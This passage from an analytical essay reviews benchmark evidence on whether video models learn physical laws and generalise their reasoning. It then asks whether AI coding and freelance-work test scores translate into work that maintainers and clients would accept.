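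*PhyCo* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. Its model takes explicit settings for force, friction, bounciness and deformation, and its physics training used only simulated clips. The paper reports that the model handles new types of object and motion, but supports this with selected example clips. New types of motion are also a different test from speeds beyond the trained range. The model seems to be an existing video model with added controls, so it would already have learned a good deal from ordinary footage.

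### Continuing a filmed experiment

Motamed and colleagues' benchmark, Physics-IQ, tests released models on real events. The team filmed 66 experiments, each twice and from three fixed angles. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay up. A model gets up to three seconds of video, or a single frame if it accepts only one, usually with a description of the scene. It must generate the next five seconds.

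A program marks the areas where the generated video changes and compares them with those that changed in the real recording. Three measures cover where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. The simplest divides the overlap by the combined area. If 100 pixels change in each video and 50 of them coincide, the result is 50/150, or 33%. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between the pixels. Two recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues set the similarity between such recordings at 100 on the final scale.

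The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos were the most realistic. A language model that can process video compared real clips with generated ones and had to pick the generated clip in each pair. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86.9% of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere.

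Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. With only eight models, a correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Sora also lost points for cutting to other shots and moving the camera, but these failures to follow instructions are weak evidence about its grasp of physics.

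In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found further problems of this kind. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions. One gave no indication of how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, which nobody could work out from a single frame. Fifty-nine videos, including some of those 69, contained changes unrelated to the experiment that still counted as movement. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, following each model developer's advice on prompts, and removed the irrelevant movement.

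They also changed the scoring. The original formula averaged over the whole dataset, so some experiments influenced the result more than others. It also subtracted the raw pixel error, which was so small that it lowered none of the original eight models' scores by more than about three points. The new version scores each video separately and gives the four measures equal weight.

Better prompts raised the scores of five of the six newer models that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Sora 2 gained the most, because it moved the camera less. Removing irrelevant movement lowered every score. Together, the two corrections changed the order of about four of the 15 pairs of models, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Someone who used the original benchmark to find the model with the best physics could therefore have picked the wrong one.

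### Errors that people can see

In Physion-Eval, Zhang and colleagues instead asked people to look for mistakes in generated videos. They started with 2,486 real clips that clearly show a physical process. Five models, including Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, generated their own versions from a clip's first frame and a caption. Two annotators with science or engineering degrees examined each video, and a third settled disagreements.

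They found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones, which show activities such as cutting and pouring. The third-person rate ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5 to 93.1% for Hailuo 2.3. Typical errors were objects that vanished and materials that behaved wrongly, such as ice that grew as it melted.

These rates are for scenes chosen because they are physically demanding, and a single brief error is enough for a video to count as flawed, so they don't mean that over 80% of everything the models generate looks wrong to a casual viewer. In a separate test, 16 untrained people watched real clips mixed with generated ones that the researchers had selected for their clear errors. They called the third-person generated clips realistic only 25 to 37 percentage points less often than the real ones, so they evidently missed many of the errors.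 For first-person clips, the gap was 48 to 62 points.

### Coherent videos with the wrong motion

A video can also contain errors too subtle for people to see. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for these by measuring the motion. Eight models each generated four videos for 40 tasks, and tracking software extracted quantities such as positions, angles and periods.

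Most tasks use ratios to avoid the problem of unknown scale. A ball thrown at 45° with speed v reaches a height of v²/4g and lands v²/g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height is therefore a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed and however large the ball appears on screen. A dropped ball should fall a distance proportional to the square of the time, so four times as far in two seconds as in one.

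A language model first gives each video a coherence score C from 0 to 100, based on whether objects persist and move continuously. The measurements produce a physics score P. The total is:

S = 0.15C + 0.85P

If C is below 80, P counts as zero. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76.

The free-fall task shows that a video can be coherent and still get the physics wrong. Every video passed the coherence check, yet the average total was only 26.61. Since the coherence score, C, was at least 80, it must have contributed 12 to 15 points to that total. The average physics score was therefore only about 14 to 17 out of 100. The ball kept its appearance and fell smoothly, but it didn't fall as gravity requires.

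The models did much better on some other tasks. All eight scored above 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels. Two models scored above 97 on charged spheres that repel each other, while the other six scored no more than 15. But every model got a physics score of zero for melting ice with a stone inside it.

The scoring is strict. In one pendulum task, a 20% error in the tested ratio halves the score for that measurement. The software works under clean conditions, giving simple animations with correct physics an average score of 97.5. But it may lose track of objects more often in generated footage, so a low score could sometimes reflect bad tracking as well as bad physics.

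### What each scoring method misses

Human judgement is expensive, so many researchers use a model to judge the videos. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with people. After excluding careless raters, the study had scores from 352 people, who rated videos by eight models from 1 to 5. No video model averaged above 3.3 overall, and the models did worse on the motion and collisions of solid objects than on fluids or optics.

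Lin and colleagues measured a judge's bias as the difference between its average score and the human average, divided by the human average. They calculated this for each physical law and quality tested, then averaged the absolute values. The result was 16.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini tended to score videos too low and Claude too high. In one video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, people gave the reflection 4.7 and Gemini gave it 1, on the mistaken grounds that the reflected spout should point the same way as the real one.

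The wording of the prompt greatly affected the models' scores. Gemini rated fluid scenes 1.86 on average, while people rated them 3.57, but its average rose to 3.29 when the prompt listed specific things to check. Asking Claude to explain its reasoning more than doubled its bias. In Physion-Eval, by contrast, model judges were mostly too lenient and accepted videos with obvious errors. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

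Lin and colleagues trained their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human scores and reduced the bias to 3.3%. They tested it only on videos from Veo 3.1, which they had left out of its training. But low average bias doesn't prove that a judge can tell good videos from bad ones, because a judge that gave every video the average human score would have no average bias either.

| Scoring method | Example | What it can miss or get wrong |
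|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a recording | Physics-IQ, by Motamed and colleagues | Treats a different but possible outcome as an error, and confuses camera movement with bad physics |
| Human experts | Physion-Eval, by Zhang and colleagues | Misses small errors in speed or timing, and costs a lot |
| Model judges | The judges tested by Lin and colleagues | Miss visible errors or invent them, and change with the wording |
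| Measured quantities | The 40 tasks of Gao and colleagues | Ignore anything the task doesn't measure, and depend on accurate tracking |

All four methods can also give a model credit for following the prompt. Lin and colleagues put the expected outcome in their prompts, for example that a ball rolls to the edge of a table and falls off. This makes the videos easier to score, but a model could show the fall just because the prompt asked for it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about a falling apple.

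### What it would take to have learned a law

Suppose a model has seen balls leave the edge of a table at sideways speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second, and is then tested on one moving at 6. Without air resistance, a ball with sideways speed v travels vt sideways in time t and drops by ½gt². After half a second, the test ball should be 3 metres from the table and 1.2 metres lower, the same drop as for the slower balls, since sideways speed doesn't affect it. A model that copies the nearest training case would slow the ball to about 4 metres per second and put it only 2 metres away.

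One correct clip doesn't show that a video model has learned a physical law. A model that has learned the law should be about as accurate when a ball moves at 6 or 8 metres per second as at 3, and changing the ball's colour should make no difference. Kang and colleagues' models failed both requirements. Demanding perfect precision would be too strict, though. People know a lot about how things fall, yet many expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down, when it actually keeps moving forwards.

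Much of the evidence is compatible with partial learning, in which a model learns regularities that hold in familiar cases but not the full law. Kang and colleagues' models filled small gaps between trained speeds and combined familiar events in new ways, which they could not have done by only replaying stored clips. The free-fall videos also fit this explanation, because the models have learned that unsupported things drop but not how the distance grows with time. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly describes current models as capturing regularities that accompany physical behaviour without enforcing the laws.

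*Apple-π* (2026) found that models did better on scenes involving one physical law than on scenes where the result of one law was the starting point for the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same in both. Models that had fully learned each law should have been able to apply it to real scenes more easily. These failures could also come from losing track of objects in complicated scenes, which would be a problem of perception or memory rather than physics.

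If video models learn physical laws only partially, training on more varied footage should keep improving their predictions of everyday events, as training on more combinations did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The models would still be least reliable for events that are faster, larger or stranger than those people often film.

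## Whether video models carry reasoning over to new tasks

People can also use video models to solve problems. For example, they can give a model a picture of a maze as the first frame and ask for a video of a red circle sliding along the path to a green one. The video is the model's answer. If a model solved many kinds of problem it wasn't trained to solve, this would be good evidence that its abilities generalise broadly, even if its videos still showed balls falling slightly inaccurately.

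### Veo 3 on 62 tasks

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's study of its own model, Veo 3. The researchers generated 18,384 videos and concluded that Veo 3 can solve a wide range of tasks zero-shot (from an instruction alone, without training for the task). They expect video models to become general-purpose systems for vision, as language models did for text.

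Wiedemer and colleagues generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged for themselves how many succeeded. Veo 3 outlined objects, removed backgrounds, rolled a burrito and solved simple Sudokus, though not always reliably. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. This standard is reasonable for a puzzle that is nearly impossible to solve by luck, but less so for a task with only a few possible outcomes.

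"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" measures performance on seven tasks. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3. Asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number up to 93% of the time within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size from one object to another, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations.

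Counting the best of ten attempts raises scores considerably. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 14% of single attempts would solve 78% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.86^10). The actual single-attempt rate is higher if some mazes are much easier than others. By the same calculation, Veo 2 would succeed on about 1.5% of single attempts, so the improvement over Veo 2 is real. Allowing ten attempts is also reasonable when a program can pick out the correct one, as it can for a maze. It is less helpful when someone wants to know where a ball will land and gets several different answers.

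### The prompt rewriter

Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo through a service in which a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it. They acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as the Sudokus, with the video model only drawing the answer. Their scores therefore measure the two models together.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model, could not reliably solve the mazes, a robot navigation task or the symmetry puzzles when given the pictures, so the video model, Veo 3, probably contributed a good deal to solving those. This test didn't cover every task. Gemini also did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, so it may have had trouble reading the pictures rather than solving the mazes.

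A zero-shot task may still resemble something in the training footage. The internet has plenty of animated mazes and puzzle tutorials, and Veo may have trained on some of them. Veo 3 separated objects from their surroundings better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because so much footage uses green screens. On the symmetry puzzles, scores differed between the best and worst wordings of the prompt by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns.

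Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower limit on what the model can do, since results vary with the prompt and a better one might reveal more. This is fair as a claim about the model's best performance. But an ability that depends on the prompt's wording is also a sign of shallow generalisation, and users who don't know the best wording will get worse results.

### Training on a million examples

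A later project tested whether training on some reasoning tasks improves performance on others. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), or VBVR, contains 150 types of task, including mazes, symmetry puzzles and object rotation, with about a million training examples. (The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling* gives the number of task types as 200, but the paper's current version has 150.)

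A program scores each video against fixed rules. In one task, a dot must collect a key in a maze and then reach the door of the same colour. Moving through the maze counts for 30% of the score, collecting the key for 35%, reaching the door for 25% and doing these in the right order for 10%. A model can therefore score 65% for moving through the maze and collecting the key, even if the dot never reaches the door.

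People scored 0.974 out of 1 on the benchmark, which uses 100 of the task types. OpenAI's Sora 2 was the best commercial model at 0.546, followed by Google's Veo 3.1 at 0.480. The researchers then trained the open model Wan 2.2 on up to 500,000 examples. Half the test tasks were new examples of task types in the training data, and the other half were of types Wan 2.2 had not trained on.

| Training examples | Familiar task types | New task types |
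|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |

Scores levelled off well below the human level, at about 200,000 examples. Before that, much of the improvement carried over to new task types, where the score rose by 0.281, about four-fifths of the gain on familiar ones.

The remaining gap of 0.150 between familiar and new types is also weaker evidence of poor generalisation than it seems, because more than half of it (0.083) existed before training. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 scored lower on the new types too, although people did not, so these tasks are probably harder for video models in general.

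It is less clear that the model learned to reason better. One new task was to delete a marked symbol and leave everything else alone. Sora 2 deleted the symbol but then rearranged the others, while the trained model made only the requested change. All the tasks have simple graphics and a similar format, so a model could improve on most of them by learning not to disturb the rest of the picture. On a separate test of ordinary video generation, a measure of how much motion the videos contained fell from 0.53 to 0.41 after training.

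### Good-looking videos with wrong solutions

Han, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ViGoR-Bench*, found that video models often produce good-looking videos that fail to solve the problem, which they call an "illusion of reasoning". Their tasks include sorting rubbish into bins, solving equations and completing jigsaws, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results. Sora 2 Pro scored 85.5 out of 100 for visual quality but reached a correct solution only 10.1% of the time. Veo 3 scored 85.3 for visual quality and reached a correct solution 8.4% of the time.

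The low success rates are based on the last frame alone, so a model can fail if it solves the problem and then keeps animating, as Wiedemer and colleagues found Veo tends to do. When the judge rated progress towards the solution over the whole video, Sora 2 Pro scored 34.8 out of 100. The judge also disagreed with human experts on about a fifth of its pass-or-fail decisions. Even so, the image model Nano Banana Pro solved 46.4% of the tasks, so they were not impossible for a machine.

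*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks designed to suit video models better, with realistic pictures and problems that a model can solve in a clip of five to ten seconds. It includes a task only if at least one leading model solved an easy sample and at least one failed. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by a score for obeying the rules, so a model can't do well by barely moving anything or by jumping straight to the final state. If a model breaks a rule x times, it gets 1/(x + 1) of the marks for that rule. A video that reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules once would score 87.5 out of 100.

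ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the best average score, 51.0, while Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Models could earn partial credit, so 51.0 doesn't mean Seedance solved half the tasks. The way He and colleagues selected tasks also kept scores away from both ends of the scale, so the average is weak evidence of how well models solve visual problems in general. The errors are more informative. In one video, a cup stayed in place on the lid of a laptop as the lid tilted. In another, a second car appeared while the first drove through a maze.

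He and colleagues also tested the version of Wan 2.2 trained on VBVR. Their test of transfer is stricter than VBVR's own because a different team designed the tasks and the pictures look very different. They grouped the tasks by how closely their structure matched that of the VBVR training tasks.

| Match with the training tasks | Original Wan 2.2 | After VBVR training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
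| Close | 15.3 | 55.8 | +40.5 |
| Partial | 17.8 | 34.9 | +17.1 |
| None | 29.2 | 35.4 | +6.2 |

The large gain in the first row is evidence against shallow generalisation, because the model had trained on plain drawings but could apply what it learned to realistic scenes. But the gain shrank as the tasks became less similar to the training tasks, as narrow generalisation would produce. Two other models trained on VBVR gained much less overall. On unrelated tasks, one improved by 3.7 points and the other got worse by 3.6.

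Some of the gain on unrelated tasks also seems to come from tidier videos. On a knot-untying task, Wan 2.2 succeeded hardly more often after training than before, but its score for obeying the rules rose from 0.02 to 0.34.

### Frames or denoising steps

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that video models might reason in a similar way, with each frame building on the last, and called this a "chain of frames".

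Most diffusion models remove noise from the whole clip at once rather than generating frames in order, so the clip's end takes shape together with its beginning. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps rather than across the frames. At each step, they calculated the model's current estimate of the finished video. In a maze, the early estimates showed several routes at once, and all but one faded in later steps. They found overlapping candidates like these in 72% of the 200 examples they examined.

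Wang and colleagues tested this idea by replacing frames with random noise during denoising. Replacing every frame at a single step lowered the VBVR score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame at every step lowered it much less. They concluded that the denoising steps matter more than the frames.

This comparison is uneven. The first disruption wipes out the whole video at that step, while the second leaves all the other frames intact, so the first should do more damage wherever the reasoning takes place. The second result is more informative, because if each frame depended on the one before, ruining one should have spoiled all the later ones. Instead, the model could usually repair the ruined frame from the frames on either side.

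### Early mistakes tend to stay

If a model explores several solutions while it removes the noise, it might also correct a mistake. Wang and colleagues show examples in which this seems to happen, such as a rotated shape that first has the wrong number of cubes and later the right number.

He and colleagues examined the intermediate estimates of four open models at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40, and recorded whether the visible solution had changed. A wrong solution became right in at most 0.9% of cases between any two checkpoints, and never after step 4. (The percentages fit a sample of 117 videos, in which case 0.9% is a single video.) Between steps 10 and 20, by contrast, 24.8% of the videos switched from one wrong solution to another.

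Self-correction is therefore possible but rare, at least in these models. The solution was usually recognisable by denoising step 4, and most of the later steps only made it sharper. So if the answer is wrong, generating a new video would probably work better than adding denoising steps to the old one.

Wang and colleagues improved the early decisions by running the same model from three random starting points and averaging part of its internal activity in the first step. This raised the VBVR score modestly, from 0.685 to 0.716, without extra training.

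### Long chains of events

Some problems have to be solved in order. If one billiard ball hits a second, which then hits a third, the second ball's path has to be worked out before the third's. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026), Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues trained models on simulated collisions like these. The models' predictions got worse as the chain of collisions grew longer, even with more denoising steps. This decline largely disappeared in videos of the same length with only one ball, so video length was not the main problem.

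Diaz Chao and colleagues also prove that extra denoising steps don't let a model work through a longer chain when only one outcome is possible, roughly because an ideal model would already predict the correct video at the first step. The network has to work out the whole chain in one pass through its layers, and the later steps repeat the same kind of pass. *K2V* (2026) explains that the number of layers stays the same however long the clip is, so a long enough chain will exceed what the network can do.

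This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues saw. A model can use the denoising steps to choose among several complete solutions, but not to work out a long sequence one event at a time. The proof doesn't directly cover puzzles with many valid solutions, although these may also require a long series of moves that depend on earlier ones.

One remedy is to generate the video in order. *K2V* produces a few key frames one after another, then has the video model fill in the motion between them. *S2PD* (2026) generates the rough structure in order, then refines all the frames together. It reports that such methods did better than ordinary diffusion on games and physical simulations when the models had the same size and training budget. The ordinary models did not catch up when given more training data.

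### Generating a solution move by move

*ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that generating frames in order helps with reasoning. It uses six kinds of planning problem from VBVR, including the Tower of Hanoi, sliding puzzles and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A video counts as a success only if it reaches the goal and every move is legal.

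Two models that other researchers had trained on VBVR solved 11.3% and 7.7% of these problems, even though Zhang and colleagues marked them more leniently, forgiving minor errors. The first is the trained Wan 2.2 that scored 0.685 on the full VBVR benchmark. The planning problems are harder than most of that benchmark, and VBVR's partial credit can give an unsolved puzzle almost as high a score as a solved one.

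Zhang and colleagues then trained a smaller version of Wan 2.2 on the six problems in two ways, with the same data and training budget. The usual method, which generates all frames together, solved 22.3%. Their method, ViDecide, generates one short segment at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, and learns to produce a frame with a red border when it has finished. It solved 74.8%.

| Problem | All frames together | One segment at a time |
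|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8% | 37% |
| Sliding puzzle | 9% | 61% |
| Sokoban | 39% | 75% |
| Visiting all rewards by a short route | 71% | 93% |

Most failures of the usual method were illegal moves. Zhang and colleagues left mazes out of their main comparison because every method solved more than 98% of them after training. They argue that a maze doesn't require reasoning about how one state leads to the next, since the walls never change and a model can find the whole route at once. If so, Veo 3's success with mazes is poor evidence that it could solve problems where each move changes which moves are possible next.

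The new method also did better on larger puzzles. After training on Sokoban with up to three boxes, it solved 51% of puzzles with four boxes and 37% with five, while the usual method solved 0% and 2%. It therefore generalised beyond its training range, whereas the small physics models described earlier failed to generalise to speeds outside theirs.

### Whether the ceiling is architectural

The VBVR paper suggests that scores levelled off because of fundamental limits in current video architectures, and The Decoder's article gives the same explanation. The experiment alone can't establish this, because the researchers added examples without changing the architecture or the set of task types. They found a similar plateau in LTX-2.3, a second model with a different design, but they trained it on the same data with the same procedure.

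Too little variety in the training data could explain much of the gap on new task types. Increasing the training set from 200,000 to 500,000 examples added more mazes and key puzzles but no new kinds of problem. In work by He and colleagues, gains depended on similarity to the training tasks, which also suggests that more kinds of task would help. But a lack of variety can't easily explain why scores on familiar types stopped at 0.771, because the model had thousands of examples of each.

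The training method may have lowered those scores. The VBVR researchers used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This takes less computation but limits how much a model, in this case Wan 2.2, can change. Zhang and colleagues retrained all of their model's parameters, and it still solved only 22.3% of the planning problems when generating video in the usual way, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

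The noise levels used in training also matter. When a clip contains little noise, most of the answer is still visible and the model only has to sharpen it, but with heavy noise it has to predict what happens next. Zhang and colleagues shifted their training towards noisier clips, which raised success on a set of robot planning tasks from 33.3% to 73.9% without changing the architecture. The VBVR researchers may therefore have reached a limit of their training schedule rather than of the model.

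Models may also fail because they follow instructions poorly. He and colleagues wrote prompts that described the full solution, so the model only had to carry it out. This helped some models a little, but the models still often failed to show the whole solution correctly. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in carrying out a solution, not just finding one. This also makes it less likely that a prompt rewriter could account for most of Veo 3's successes. However, some solutions are hard to put into words, so even a full description may have left out details the model needed.

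Finally, the tests may use pictures that look too little like ordinary video. When He and colleagues redrew some of their realistic scenes as line art, the ranking of the models changed, and the open models were especially sensitive to the difference. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) proposes using an image model to turn a sketch of a ball and ramps into a realistic scene with billiard balls and wooden shelves before the video model starts. Unfamiliar pictures could explain part of Sora 2's low score on VBVR, but not the plateau of a model that had already trained on hundreds of thousands of such drawings, or the best model's score of only 51.0 on He and colleagues' realistic scenes.

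There is fairly strong evidence that generating all frames together seriously limits video models on problems that require many dependent moves. Zhang and colleagues changed how the model generates video while keeping the data and budget the same, and success more than tripled. For the rest of VBVR, where many tasks need only one or two changes to a picture, it is still unclear how much the architecture limits performance.

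Generating frames in order may also do little to help models with new kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark and did not test any of them on unrelated problems. Scores fell even when only the layout changed. A model trained on the Tower of Hanoi with three places for the blocks solved 98% of test puzzles when the places were in a row and 74% when they formed a triangle. With four places in a square, it solved 18%, barely more than the 16% of a model that generated all frames together.

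## From a passed test to useful work

The third premise is that ability produces work that is still useful after someone has had to check and repair it. Software is a good place to test this because researchers can score the same code with automatic tests and by asking the people who would have to maintain it.

### What maintainers would accept

A programmer who has fixed a bug in an open-source project submits the change as a "pull request". A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either merges it into the official code or asks for revisions. SWE-bench Verified leaves out this review and counts a change as correct if it passes the tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much difference the review makes.

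METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 contributions for 95 of the 500 tasks. Five models had written these, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers said whether they would merge each contribution and, if not, gave the main reason.

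The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Code review is partly a matter of taste, so even good work is sometimes rejected. METR therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's contributions, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human repairs pass the tests.

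After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply average scores of about 58% on the tests and an adjusted 33% with maintainers.

The human baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 repairs. The true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests. When it checked failed contributions to 27 tasks, it found one task where the tests had rejected valid work. With so few tasks checked, the true share could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that unfair tests are not rare. The gap may therefore be somewhat smaller than 24 points, but it is unlikely to disappear.

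Overly strict reviewers don't explain the gap either. The maintainers estimated how close each contribution was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human repairs were at least 80% of the way there. When METR used this easier standard, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the test. Some rejected contributions had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many contributions went from failing outright to working and falling short only on code quality.

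It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so chance could account for the difference. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only the best models of their day, and it reversed on one of the three projects. The study is therefore good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much usable code the models produced, but weak evidence that it overstated how fast they were improving.

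METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets feedback and can revise the work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

### What a rejected draft is worth

In METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed the tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its contributions closely and judged that none was ready to merge. Such contributions can still save time if they need only a little repair.

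Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one did not do its main job properly despite passing. The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of these four, and 42 minutes on average across all 15.

Since the tasks had taken people 78 minutes, even this model's drafts could in principle save 36 minutes each. But the programmer also has to read unfamiliar code and find the faults before repairing them. If that takes longer than 36 minutes, writing the code from scratch would have been quicker. The estimates are also rough, because the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

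These were mature projects with hundreds of contributors and strict rules. A scientist who only wants to run a script once doesn't need full documentation, so code that is useless to such a project could still be good enough for the scientist.

### Small errors in long jobs

Small error rates compound over the steps of a job, as they do over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

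This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the model corrects half of its mistakes, each step ends up right 97.5% of the time, and the ten-step job succeeds 78% of the time. Errors can also come in clusters. If a model misinterprets one job in 20 and gets every step of it wrong, but does the other 19 perfectly, it gets 95% of steps right and completes 95% of jobs.

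Repair matters most in programming, where a model can run its code and find what fails. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an extreme case, in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own disk and network drivers, windows and a login screen.

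The model must have corrected many of its mistakes, because no system could get through that much work if they all stayed in place. Like the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, this is a success outside any benchmark. But a prototype only has to work well enough to demonstrate, while an operating system that people trust with their files would have to meet a much higher standard. Anthropic also chose which experiment to publicise.

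### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks are designed to measure usefulness more directly, by comparing a model's work with a professional's work on the same assignment, but their results differ widely.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, including nurses, lawyers, estate agents and mechanical engineers. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the professionals who designed the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of tasks on which they rate its work at least as good as the person's. Clark, in *Import AI 429*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came first when GDPval launched in 2025, with 47.6%.

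The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the projects cost about $630 and took 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects.

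Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two tests for Epoch AI in February 2026:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts devised them for the test | Clients had paid for them |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
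| Standard | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Both tests apply nearly the same standard and supply everything the model needs, so neither the standard nor missing information can explain much of the difference. Length doesn't seem to explain it either. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success within the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer, although by the simple calculation above, a 29-hour project should fail far more often than a 7-hour one. Models fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish others in minutes when a person would need hours.

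That leaves the type of work as the most likely cause. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of visual work, at which models are weak. The tools also held the models back. Brand and Burnham point out that the models worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop, and that in one set-up they had to produce video with Google's Veo 3, whose errors then counted against them. The first models also had only an hour per project. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the organisers extended the time and installed more software, so poor conditions were not the main problem.

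Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety, which runs it with Scale Labs, published these results in July 2026:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier best) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Many reports give Claude Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this initial figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished. If the model had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

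Part of the rise comes from better conditions. The three newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the other two, because it costs more to run. The fourfold rise since Claude Opus 4.6 therefore reflects the combined progress of the models and the software around them, and customers benefit from both.

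At these budgets, a model can succeed on some projects without saving the client money. If Claude Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8%, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The true cost is lower, since many projects stay under the limit. Clients could also save a lot if they knew which projects the model was good at and used it only for those. At launch, the successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

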